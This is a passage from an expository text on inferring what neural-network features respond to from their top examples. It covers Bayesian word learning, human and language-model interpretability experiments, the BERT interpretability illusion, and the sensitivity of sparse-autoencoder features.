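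Seeing a second and third Dalmatian called "fep" doesn't rule out "dog" or "animal" as the word's meaning, because a Dalmatian is both. But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for three randomly chosen feps all to be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum express this with Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a meaning was before the examples with how probable the examples would be if that meaning were correct.

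Let h be a possible meaning and |h| the number of things it covers. If each example is a random draw from those things, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|. For n independent draws, with repeats allowed, the probability of the whole set X is

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that h covers every example. If it doesn't, the probability is zero. This is the *size principle*: among the meanings that fit, smaller ones predict the examples better, and their advantage grows rapidly with the number of examples.

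Suppose "dalmatian" covers 10 things and "dog" covers 100. The probability of drawing three particular Dalmatians at random is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000, if the word being learned means "dalmatian", and (1/100)³, or 1 in 1,000,000, if it means "dog". The examples therefore favour the narrower meaning by 1,000 to 1.

The learner's conclusion also depends on what they believed before seeing the examples. People use words for dogs in general more often than words for one breed, so suppose a learner begins by thinking "dog" is 20 times more likely than "dalmatian". Each Dalmatian they see multiplies the odds in favour of "dalmatian" by 10. After one, "dog" is still twice as likely, but after three, "dalmatian" is 50 times more likely. This matches the change in the students' choices. The learner needs the prior opinion, because someone who considered every possible set equally likely would always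 favour the set that contained only the examples.

The same reasoning can help when it is unclear which aspect of an example a word refers to. In an experiment that Xu and Tenenbaum discuss, people saw a solid lump of unfamiliar material with an irregular shape and preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several lumps with the same irregular shape, they preferred "a blicket", as if it named a kind of object. If the word meant only the material, the repeated shape would be a strange coincidence.

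Children reason in a similar way. In another experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, children who heard one toy named three times extended the word to 40 percent of the toys in the next broader category, such as other kinds of dog. Children who heard three similar toys named once each extended it to only 6 percent. They apparently counted separate examples rather than how often they heard the word.

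The effect may depend on how people encounter the examples. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell (2017), in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, had adults learn words from uses spread over different situations. The adults mostly took a word to mean something like "dog" even when every example was a Dalmatian, and Wang and colleagues found no change when they used five examples instead of three. So people don't always make the inference that the size principle describes, even though it is sound when the examples are random.

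### Why top examples lose the factor of 1,000

The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn at random from everything the word covers. Xu and Tenenbaum report an experiment in which this was plainly false. An experimenter named one unfamiliar object, then asked the learner to point to two others with the same name. Children would earn a sticker if both were right, so they had a reason to pick the objects most like the first. The experimenter then confirmed their choices.

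These learners had much the same three examples as another group, for whom the experimenter had chosen all three, but they extended the word more broadly. They were right, because their cautious choices would have been correct whether the word's meaning was narrow or broad. Every meaning that fitted the examples predicted them equally well, so the size principle no longer applied.

A feature's top examples aren't random draws either, because researchers sort inputs by activation and show the highest. Imagine a collection of 100 dog pictures, 10 of them of Dalmatians. A narrow feature activates only on the Dalmatians. A broad feature activates on all 100 dogs but most strongly on the Dalmatians. In both cases, the top three examples are certain to be Dalmatians:

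P(top three are Dalmatians | narrow feature) = 1

P(top three are Dalmatians | broad feature with a peak at Dalmatians) = 1

The examples therefore fit both features equally well, and the factor of 1,000 falls to 1. Showing all ten Dalmatians would not help, because they are the top ten pictures for both features. The features differ only from the eleventh picture onwards, where only the broad one is still active.

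The top three count against a feature that responds equally to every dog. If the order were random, three Dalmatians would come first with probability 10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98, or about 1 in 1,350. This shows that the feature responds most strongly to Dalmatians, but it may still respond to other dogs. A reader who applies the size principle to a ranked list will confuse what the feature responds to most strongly with everything it responds to.

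Drawing examples at random from all the inputs that activate the feature would restore the factor. Three random draws from the broad feature would all be Dalmatians only 1 time in 1,000. This may partly explain why Paulo and colleagues got a better label for their "buffer" feature when they sampled from the whole range of activations.

Even when examples are drawn at random, the strength of the evidence depends on the dataset. Suppose that 90 of the 100 dog pictures showed Dalmatians. Three random draws from the broad feature would then all be Dalmatians 73 percent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), so three Dalmatians would favor the narrow feature by less than 1.4 to 1. For a feature, |h| therefore has to measure how often suitable inputs occur in the data, not how many kinds of thing the concept covers.

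### Examples from a teacher

A good teacher can convey a concept with fewer examples than random draws would need, provided the learner knows that someone is teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish teaching from two kinds of random sampling. In *weak sampling*, someone picks any object at random and says whether the word applies to it. In *strong sampling*, which the size principle assumes, they pick at random from the things the word does apply to. A teacher instead chooses examples d for a concept h according to what the learner will conclude:

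P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among all the examples that fit. The learner interprets the examples by asking which concept would have led a helpful teacher to choose them. Each one's strategy depends on the other's, so solving the model means finding a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other.

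Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which eighteen students saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help another person work out where it was. After adjustment for area, 87 percent of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97 percent of those outside were close to its edges.

Other students played the learner. When they believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle, they tended to draw the rectangle with those points near its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves showed no such tendency, because they had no reason to think the points marked the edges of the concept.

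A list of top examples is nearly the opposite of what these teachers provided. If a feature responds most strongly at the centre of its range and more weakly towards the edges, its top examples cluster near the centre. A reader who treated these examples as corners would draw far too small a rectangle. The list also lacks near-miss negatives, which are points just outside the edge.

A page of activating inputs also lacks a speaker whose intentions the reader could work out. In a study that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one thing to it and exclaimed "Oops!", then did another and exclaimed "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action. In another, an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", and many worked out that "chromium" meant the olive-green colour of the other tray. The contrast with "blue" showed them that the word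 referred to colour. A page of activating inputs gives no clues like these unless a researcher adds them.

A program could provide some of the missing help. The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' equation needs to know which examples belong to the concept and to predict what the learner will conclude, but doesn't need to put the concept into words. A program can run the network on any given input to check whether the feature activates, and a language model could act as the learner. The program could then search for the set of examples that best helps the language model predict the feature's activations on new inputs.

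How people teach suggests what such a program might look for. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, or text-search patterns, by giving strings that did or did not match. Their examples were clustered, unlike random draws, and the researchers adapted an existing learning algorithm to use this clustering. A program that chose examples for a language model would still face Quine's original problem, though, because its choices would help people only as far as what people find similar is also similar in the model.

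## How well can people and language models predict a feature from its examples?

Several research groups have measured how well people generalise from a feature's examples. They show people inputs that activate the feature and ask which new inputs also activate it. Early experiments used photographs and neurons in image networks, and later ones used texts and SAE features of language models. People usually do much better than chance, but some of their success comes from how the researchers chose the test items.

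### Which of two images?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to test whether people could predict activations in a network's middle layers. They used Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Each filter computes an activation for every position in an image, and the researchers averaged each filter's activations into one per image.

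Ten people were shown two new photographs, one that activated a feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strong one. Alongside these, they saw nine example photographs that activated the feature very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. Across 45 features, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing.

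The researchers mainly wanted to test synthetic images, which an algorithm makes by adjusting pixels until the activation is as high as possible, and included photographs only as a baseline. With synthetic examples, people were right only 82 percent of the time and took almost four seconds longer to answer correctly than with photographs. Many researchers had believed that synthetic images would show more precisely what a feature responds to.

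In a further experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 73 percent with one strong photograph and 91 percent with nine strong and nine weak ones. People who knew about this kind of network did no better than people who didn't.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by taking the strong test photograph from the top 110 of 50,000 and the weak one from the bottom 20. People could often choose correctly with only a rough idea of the theme. The researchers wrote that correct choices often surprised them, and that they could not explain how people had made them. For some of the harder features, the test photographs shared several things with the examples, and it wasn't clear which of them mattered.

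Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found similar results in a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which covered 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. People who saw natural examples were right about 80 percent of the time. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1).

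For two of the networks, the researchers then took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. They kept the same examples, but accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th percentile. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the feature more strongly than almost all others, so the people who scored 80 percent had learned to recognise only a small part of what the feature responds to.

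People can also pass the two-image test by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two of the networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, but replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about the feature. People should then have scored 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. They scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, a network with a newer design. They could still see the weak examples, so if those showed corn and one of the test photographs did too, a person could reject that photograph without knowing what the feature responds to.

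The size of this advantage depends on the network, so raw scores are hard to compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent, but ViT-B/32 did better relative to the baselines that Colin and colleagues found.

### Which part of the image?

The photographs in the two-image test usually differ in many ways, and noticing one difference may be enough to choose correctly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test that requires more precise knowledge. They took a photograph that strongly activates a feature in Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. People had to say which copy activated the feature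 more strongly.

Suppose all nine examples are photographs of dogs. The feature might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, and the examples don't show which, because dogs' eyes and faces nearly always appear together. Someone who knows only that the feature involves dogs can't tell whether a patch over the eyes matters more than one over the muzzle. The test roughly measures how much of this ambiguity of aspect remains after people have seen the examples.

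In one experiment, seeing a feature's examples improved people's predictions only slightly. In each condition, 50 people recruited online answered 18 questions. Those who saw nine natural examples were right 66 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who saw no examples. The examples therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between 60 percent and a perfect score. People who saw synthetic images did no better than those who saw natural ones. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only one to six percentage points, so lack of effort or experience probably doesn't explain the low scores.

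People can choose correctly 60 percent of the time without examples because networks tend to respond to the same parts of a photograph that people notice. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how often someone would be right if they ignored the examples and followed a simple rule. Always choosing the copy whose patch covered less of the main object was right 63 percent of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch hid the plainer area, such as blue sky.

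In another condition, the researchers blurred everything in each example except the patch that mattered most to the feature. People still scored in the same range of 66 to 67 percent. Seeing the exact place may not have told them whether its colour, texture or shape mattered, just as pointing to a sheet of paper, in Wittgenstein's example, doesn't show whether you mean its colour or its shape.

People who saw the same examples often gave different answers. Their average agreement was at most 0.40 for any pair of conditions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores also varied between features. One that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern was fairly easy, while people did worse than chance on another.

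The test measures this ambiguity imperfectly. Some errors may instead come from features that respond to several unrelated things, or from pairs of copies whose activations were nearly equal. The test can also miss ambiguity. For example, a patch that covers a dog's eyes hides both their colour and their shape, so a person who wrongly thought the feature responded to any dark circle could still answer correctly.

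A later study repeated the covered-patch test with 191 people on three other networks, using synthetic images as the examples. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes the study's design, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than the two older networks. Synthetic images made with the 2021 study's method gave no significant advantage over the control condition.

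Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with a task that has no wrong image to eliminate. They showed people nine photographs that activated an SAE feature, heatmaps of where it was active in each, and a synthetic image. People then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature was active. Let p be the proportion of the photograph with lower activation than the clicked point, and let m be the proportion with activation below the average. For a click on a point above the average, the score is

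s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

A click exactly at the average scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. If 80 percent of the photograph has below-average values and the clicked point has a higher value than 90 percent of the photograph, the score is 0.75.

The median score ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the six vision transformers. These scores are well above 0.5, but that comparison can overstate how much the examples helped. Someone who ignored them and clicked on the main object might also beat the average, as the simple rules did in the covered-patch test. The feature also mattered to the network in all the new photographs, so people only had to say where it was active, not whether it was.

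People judged their own understanding poorly. In a separate task, participants described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68, even though these had the lowest score on the clicking task.

### Finding the odd text out

Some researchers define a feature's interpretability as success at such tests. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) cites Wittgenstein and gives a philosophical reason: for many everyday categories, nobody has managed to state conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. The paper therefore proposes to measure interpretability by people's judgements. Paulo and Belrose take the same approach to language models, counting a feature as interpretable if people can recognise the inputs that activate it.

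The paper measures this with *intruder detection*, a task researchers developed in 2009 to judge whether lists of words had a common topic. The judge sees five short texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder, and a random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. In the paper's illustration, the activating texts include "2000 kg of steel were" and "10 tons of wheat in", and the intruder is about a dog out walking.

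The researchers highlight the activating tokens in the four activating texts. The intruder has none, so they highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the other texts. All four activating texts come from the same tenth, or decile, of the feature's range of activation, so the researchers can compare how easy the feature is to recognise when it is strongly active and when barely active.

Paulo and Belrose tested 105 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. People found the intruder 64 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time when the texts came from the highest deciles. Participants were right more than 80 percent of the time for a third of the features, but less than 30 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, for one in seven. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people can decide whether a text activates a feature by seeing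 other activating texts, without a description.

The people in this experiment were the researchers themselves, who had far more experience with SAE features than most readers of an example set. They sometimes saw several items for the same feature, so they could learn from earlier ones. They judged only 10 to 20 items per feature, which makes the score for any one feature rough. Someone with a true accuracy of 64 percent could easily get 8 or 12 out of 15 right by chance. However, on a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, so they largely agreed about which features were easy.

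Intruder detection is in one respect harder than reading an ordinary example set, because the judge isn't told which four texts are the examples and has to find the group and its theme at the same time. A person who fails might still have learned the feature if the four texts had been marked as activating.

Language models can do the task too. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, though people mostly did better. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose take the human advantage as a sign that the models were not using patterns that people can't see, because such patterns should have let the models beat people on some features.

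A model's score also depends on how much it can write before answering. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used intruder detection on a network that predicts protein structures, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They first tested the method on 20 easy features, each of which responds to a single amino acid. The judge found the intruder 17 percent of the time when it could write only 16 tokens, and 97 percent of the time when it could write up to 512, which let it compare the sequences before answering.

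### Scoring similarity automatically

Intruder detection needs a capable language model, which takes a lot of compute for an SAE with tens of thousands of features. Paulo and Belrose therefore also propose *example embedding scoring*, which uses a much smaller embedding model. This model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and is 1 if they point in the same direction.

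For each feature, the researchers take N texts that activate it, with vectors e₊, and N that do not, with vectors e₋. They then take one new text of each kind, with vectors q₊ and q₋, and calculate how much closer each is to its own group than to the other:

Δ₊ = (1/N) × ( Σ cos(q₊, e₊) − Σ cos(q₊, e₋) )

Δ₋ = (1/N) × ( Σ cos(q₋, e₋) − Σ cos(q₋, e₊) )

Each sum runs over the N texts in a group. If a new activating text has an average similarity of 0.7 to the activating group and 0.4 to the other group, then Δ₊ is 0.3. The researchers repeat this with many texts and combine the results into an AUROC score. The score is 0.5 if the method can't separate the two kinds of text and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

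This calculation requires no label and no reasoning about what the examples share. It works only if texts that activate the feature have embeddings closer to each other than to those of other texts, much as Quine's learner needs the teacher's sense of similarity. An ordinary embedding model's scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human scores on intruder detection, perhaps partly because the model didn't correctly interpret the symbols that marked the highlighted tokens.

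The correlation rose to 0.78 after the researchers trained the embedding model further on texts from about 300 features of another language model. But they had chosen those features because the features' labels scored well on two tests. The embedding model therefore learned what counts as similar from features that had already been described successfully, and it may underrate features that people can recognise but nobody has put into words.

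Paulo and Belrose also compared example embedding with intruder detection on Gemma 2 9B, a language model nearly 70 times larger than SmolLM2. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.84 over 50 features. Only language models acted as judges, so the comparison shows that the two automatic methods agree on a larger model, but not how well people can recognise that model's features.

### Strong and weak examples of one feature

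Intruder detection can also show whether a feature responds to the same thing at every activation strength. Paulo and Belrose changed the task so that all five texts activated the same feature, four from one decile and the intruder from another. Llama 3.1 70B then tried to find the intruder for 3,700 features.

If a feature only detected whether one concept was present, strong and weak texts would look alike and the judge would have to guess, scoring about 20 percent. If it measured a quantity, such as formality, the judge could easily tell apart texts from distant deciles, and a strong text among weak ones should stand out as clearly as a weak text among strong ones.

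The results fit neither account. The judge found a weak intruder among strong texts 51 percent of the time, but a strong intruder among weak texts only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because strong texts share an obvious theme and weak texts are more varied. One weak text therefore stands out among four strong ones. But when four texts are weak, the strong one may look the most typical, so the judge picks one of the others.

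The researchers conclude that most of these features don't simply respond to the presence of a single concept. A reader who learned a feature from its strongest texts might therefore be worse at recognising its weak ones. However, people still found ordinary intruders more often than chance when the texts came from the lowest decile.

### Passing the test with the wrong concept

In the illustration with the steel and the wheat, someone who thinks the feature responds to units of measurement, to numbers, or to goods bought in bulk will pick the text about the dog. All three get the item right, though they disagree about whether the feature responds to "five people" and "a kilogram is a unit of mass".

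The sixteen sentences from the earlier example show how high a score the wrong concept can earn. The feature there responds to units of measurement in recipes, and is inactive on twelve of the sentences. Suppose a judge believes that it responds to recipes in general. Eight of the twelve sentences don't come from a recipe, and the judge will correctly pick any of these as the intruder. The other four come from recipes but have no unit, so the judge has to guess among five texts. If the intruder is equally likely to be any of the twelve, the judge's expected score is

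(8 × 1 + 4 × 1/5) / 12 ≈ 73 percent

The judge scores higher than the human average of 64 percent, even though it has the wrong concept. Recipes without units would make up far less than a third of the possible intruders in ordinary text, so the same judge would score close to 100 percent there.

Jedryszek and Crook found this problem in practice. Their judge picked out the intruder 34.3 percent of the time across 141 features. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted, which chose the sequence that differed most from the rest, was right 36.3 percent of the time. The judge was right at least half the time on 17 features, and the rule was too on 16 of those.

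Many of those features respond to something narrower than an amino acid. One is active almost only where histidine begins a particular pattern of three amino acids found in certain enzymes. A judge who notices only that histidine is highlighted in all four genuine sequences can pass the test on this feature, but would wrongly expect it to be active on every histidine. Ten of the 17 features were active on at most 18 percent of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid, even with a lower threshold.

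To check what the judge had noticed, Jedryszek and Crook looked at 150 items in which the intruder had the same main amino acid highlighted as the genuine sequences. The judge found these intruders only 15.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6 percent on other items for the same features. The researchers had told the judge to start with the amino acids, which probably worsened its performance on the matched items. They recommend using matched intruders to test whether a judge has recognised the context.

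The highlights alone can reveal the intruder. When the researchers placed the intruder's highlights at random, a rule that used only highlight positions found the intruder 80.4 percent of the time, because the genuine sequences were centred on a highlighted amino acid and the intruder usually wasn't. When they instead copied the pattern of highlights from another genuine sequence, the rule did no better than chance. Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random tokens in their intruders, so their human judges may have succeeded partly because the highlights fell on unrelated words, though their texts may not have had the same positional cue.

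Tests of labels have a similar weakness. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In these tests, a language model reads a label and decides whether the highlighted tokens in a snippet fit it. Chen had to reconstruct the highlights from the software's code. The token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle of 91 percent of the activating snippets. A rule that ignored the label and accepted any snippet with its middle token highlighted had an accuracy of 97.9 percent, averaged over activating and non-activating snippets, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models. The models rarely made the same mistake on the few items where the rule was wrong, so they may not have relied on this cue.

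Chen recommends publishing each result with the score of the best rule that ignores the label. For tests of examples, the equivalent is the score that people or simple rules reach without the examples. By this standard, the covered-patch test gives the most informative result of the human experiments, because it shows both how often people were right and how much the examples helped.

None of these tests measures how well a reader would do on ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 1 percent of texts, and a reader correctly classifies 92 percent of the texts that activate it and 92 percent of those that don't. Out of 10,000 texts, the reader will correctly predict that the feature is active in 92 of the 100 that activate it, but will also predict this for 792 of the other 9,900. Only about one in ten of these predictions will be right.

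## When do the strongest examples misrepresent the rest of what a feature responds to?

A feature may also activate on inputs that look nothing like its top examples, or stay inactive on inputs that look just like them, so a reader who learns the feature from those examples can misjudge what it responds to. Suppose every top example mentions kilograms, and the reader concludes that the feature responds to units of weight. That concept is too narrow if the feature also activates weakly on the names of football clubs, and too broad if it never activates on kilograms in sentences about luggage.

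Both mistakes arise because more than one rule can fit the same top examples. "Units of weight", "units of weight and football clubs" and "units of weight, except for luggage" all fit, and they differ only on inputs the reader hasn't seen. Goodman and Kripke invented rules like these for philosophical arguments, and researchers have since found features in real networks that follow rules nearly as odd.

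### One neuron, three themes

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about top examples. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, places a marker before the first word of each sentence. Its final layer computes 768 numbers at that marker, and the researchers treated each position in this list as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through the model and looked at the ten that activated a given neuron most strongly.

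The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets. Among questions from Quora, they asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would probably have said that the neuron responded to song titles.

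To find out how common this was, people examined sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences, some contained sentences drawn at random, and some contained the top sentences for a random direction. A random direction combines the 768 numbers with arbitrary weights, so there is little reason to expect it to stand for anything. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

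| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns for neurons and for random directions were also about equally strong, covering nearly seven of the ten sentences on average. A clear theme in the top examples was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned to detect it. The themes also varied across the four collections, in which the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

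The samples are small, and the judges varied a lot. One reported about one pattern for every two sets, while another reported more than three for every two. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that the judges imagined some of the patterns. But the same judges rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so imagination can't explain most of the result.

### Why the top sentences resembled each other

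The researchers explain this geometrically. BERT's 768 numbers place each sentence at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where sentences about similar things tend to be close together. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using the numbers alone.

Two dimensions are enough to show what follows from this. Suppose a neuron's activation is a sentence's first coordinate, and the sentences fall into four groups:

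| Group | Collection | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about songs | Quora | (0.9, 5) |
| Questions about mathematics | Quora | (0.2, 4) |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | (0.8, −5) |
| School districts | Wikipedia | (0.3, −4) |

The top examples from Quora will all be about songs, and those from Wikipedia will all be dated events. The two groups are far apart in the second coordinate, but the neuron's activation doesn't depend on it. A real BERT neuron's activation doesn't depend on 767 coordinates. Each list of top examples still looks coherent because the sentences furthest out in any direction are often close together, and sentences that are close together share a subject. This applies to random directions as much as to neurons.

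If the two collections were combined, a reader who saw only the top of the list would still miss the dated events, because songs would fill it. This could easily happen in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, all ten top sentences from one collection had higher activations than any sentence from the other.

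The researchers checked whether a neuron's top sentences were about as close to each other as each was to its nearest neighbours. They measured how much the two sets of distances overlapped, from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 where people had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so closeness may be only part of the explanation.

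A few unusual sentences also appeared in many neurons' top tens. The most outlying 1 percent of the Quora questions took up 48 percent of the places, and a question about a Dr. Dre song appeared in 56 of the lists. However, the patterns remained when the researchers left out the most outlying 10 percent.

BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's range of activation into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. Within a single collection, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of words and neurons, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance. But the ten top sentences from one collection didn't show which neurons tracked the same thing across collections.

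Someone who had seen only the Quora questions that most strongly activate neuron 221 could not have ruled out that it responds to dated events as well as questions about songs. Testing more Quora questions would not have helped much, since few of them report dated events. The researchers who supposedly trained a network to recognise tanks had the same difficulty when they tested it on photographs taken in the same weather as the training photographs.

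### Have sparse autoencoders solved this?

Researchers developed SAEs partly to find features with a single subject, and SAE features pass one test that BERT's neurons failed. Paulo and colleagues generated labels for an SAE with random weights, and a scorer using those labels sorted texts with a median accuracy of 0.54, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.74 for a trained SAE. The test was also harder than looking for patterns in the top ten sentences, because the texts came from the whole range of activations. But the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested scored almost as well as ordinary ones, so a good score doesn't show that training found the right features.

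Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern parallel to the BERT experiment in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They took about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and labelled and scored them separately on four collections: the Pile (a varied collection on which one of the SAEs was trained), web pages from C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. They also repeated the process with different random draws of examples from one collection.

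To see whether a feature kept its score, they used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between measures how much scores differ from one feature to another, and σ²_within measures how much one feature's score changes between conditions. A value near 1 means that a feature easy to describe on one collection is also easy on the others. For the text-sorting test on Pythia, the ICC was only 0.15 across collections and 0.18 across random draws. For Apertus it was 0.41 and 0.07. The average score over all features hardly changed, which would hide the problem from anyone who looked only at averages.

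A feature's score can change without its theme changing. Van der Ben and colleagues note that a feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on code because it is specific to one of them. Scores also varied between draws from the same collection, which suggests that much of the variation came from the choice of examples. An automatic comparison rated the labels as similar in meaning across conditions, whereas the theme of BERT's neuron 221 changed from songs to dates. That comparison may miss real differences, though, since it can rate labels as similar because they are written in the same style. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that SAE features change theme as BERT's neurons did, but it does show that how interpretable a feature seems depends heavily on which examples someone draws.

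### Further down the list

An SAE feature's theme can also change with activation strength within a single collection. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose top examples concern nuclear weapons, including "the building of atomic bombs". At lower activations, the texts are about international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature's top examples are about the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker examples relate to spacecraft. The paper describes this pattern as common but gives no rate.

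Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied features of Google's Gemma 2 2B, also found that top examples often look clean and weaker ones much noisier. By their count, the weaker ones make up more than 98 percent of all activations. Weaker examples can still share the theme of the top ones. One feature's automatic label was "The phrase 'so far'", but people who investigated the feature found that it also activated on "thus far" and "to date". The nuclear weapons feature broadens similarly, and a reader might guess this from its top examples.

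A feature's strongest few examples can suggest a theme that the next few don't share. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, describes a feature of Gemma 3 27B whose three strongest examples all mention Redbubble, a website that prints customers' designs on products. The fourth looks like a honey shop's help page, the seventh is a note about a software bug, and the eighth is an article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. A reader would be confident about the theme after seeing the first three examples, but might give up on finding one after seeing all eight.

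This is only one feature, and the post's author chose it from 40 because two methods had given it very different labels, so it was likely to be unusual. The author also judged the examples by eye, and they may share something less obvious than their subject, such as a grammatical pattern at the activating token. The case shows that a theme can stop holding within the first few examples, but not how often this happens.

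Including weaker examples can make a feature's label worse. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples led the explainer to write a label about food and leftovers, which sorted new texts correctly 89 percent of the time. When they drew examples from the whole range instead, the explainer wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 54 percent. For the "buffer" feature, the wider sample had produced the better label.

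Whether these weak activations matter depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who cares only about strong activations can raise the threshold, which removes most of the noise from the feature's extension. Weak activations also add less to the SAE's reconstruction. But if the researcher wants to know every text on which the feature is active, the top examples leave out most of those texts.

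### New texts from old examples

The full list of activations would show every unexpected text in the collection that activates the feature, but it wouldn't directly identify texts that should activate the feature and don't. Tian and colleagues used their lookalike texts to find these missing activations. They call the share of lookalike texts that activate a feature the feature's *sensitivity*.

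Their procedure has four steps:

1. Search two million tokens of text for 15 passages that activate the feature, of which ten are the strongest and five come from a sample weighted towards strong activations. Keep the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
2. Give the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked but no label. Ask it to keep whatever the passages have in common and vary only what they vary.
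3. Run ten of its new texts through the network and the SAE.
4. Divide the number of texts that activate the feature by ten.

For a feature that activates on "watermelon", GPT-4.1-mini might write new sentences about watermelons. Because this method uses no label, a bad description can't cause a low score. However, GPT-4.1-mini still has to infer what the examples share, so it faces the same ambiguity as a human reader.

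For the main test, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million. They excluded features that had fewer than 15 examples in the two million tokens or that failed to activate on more than a tenth of their shortened examples. This left 2,061 features, including the 1,347 interpretable ones described earlier. Of the 82 that activated on at most half of the new texts, 23 activated on at most a fifth.

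About 6 percent of the interpretable features had low sensitivity. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrongly cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The 6 percent can't be applied to the whole SAE, because the 1,347 features are only about 13 percent of the original sample and include few that are rare or need a long passage of context. Features that don't activate on their own shortened examples would probably also have scored worse on short new texts, though the shortening could explain that as much as real insensitivity.

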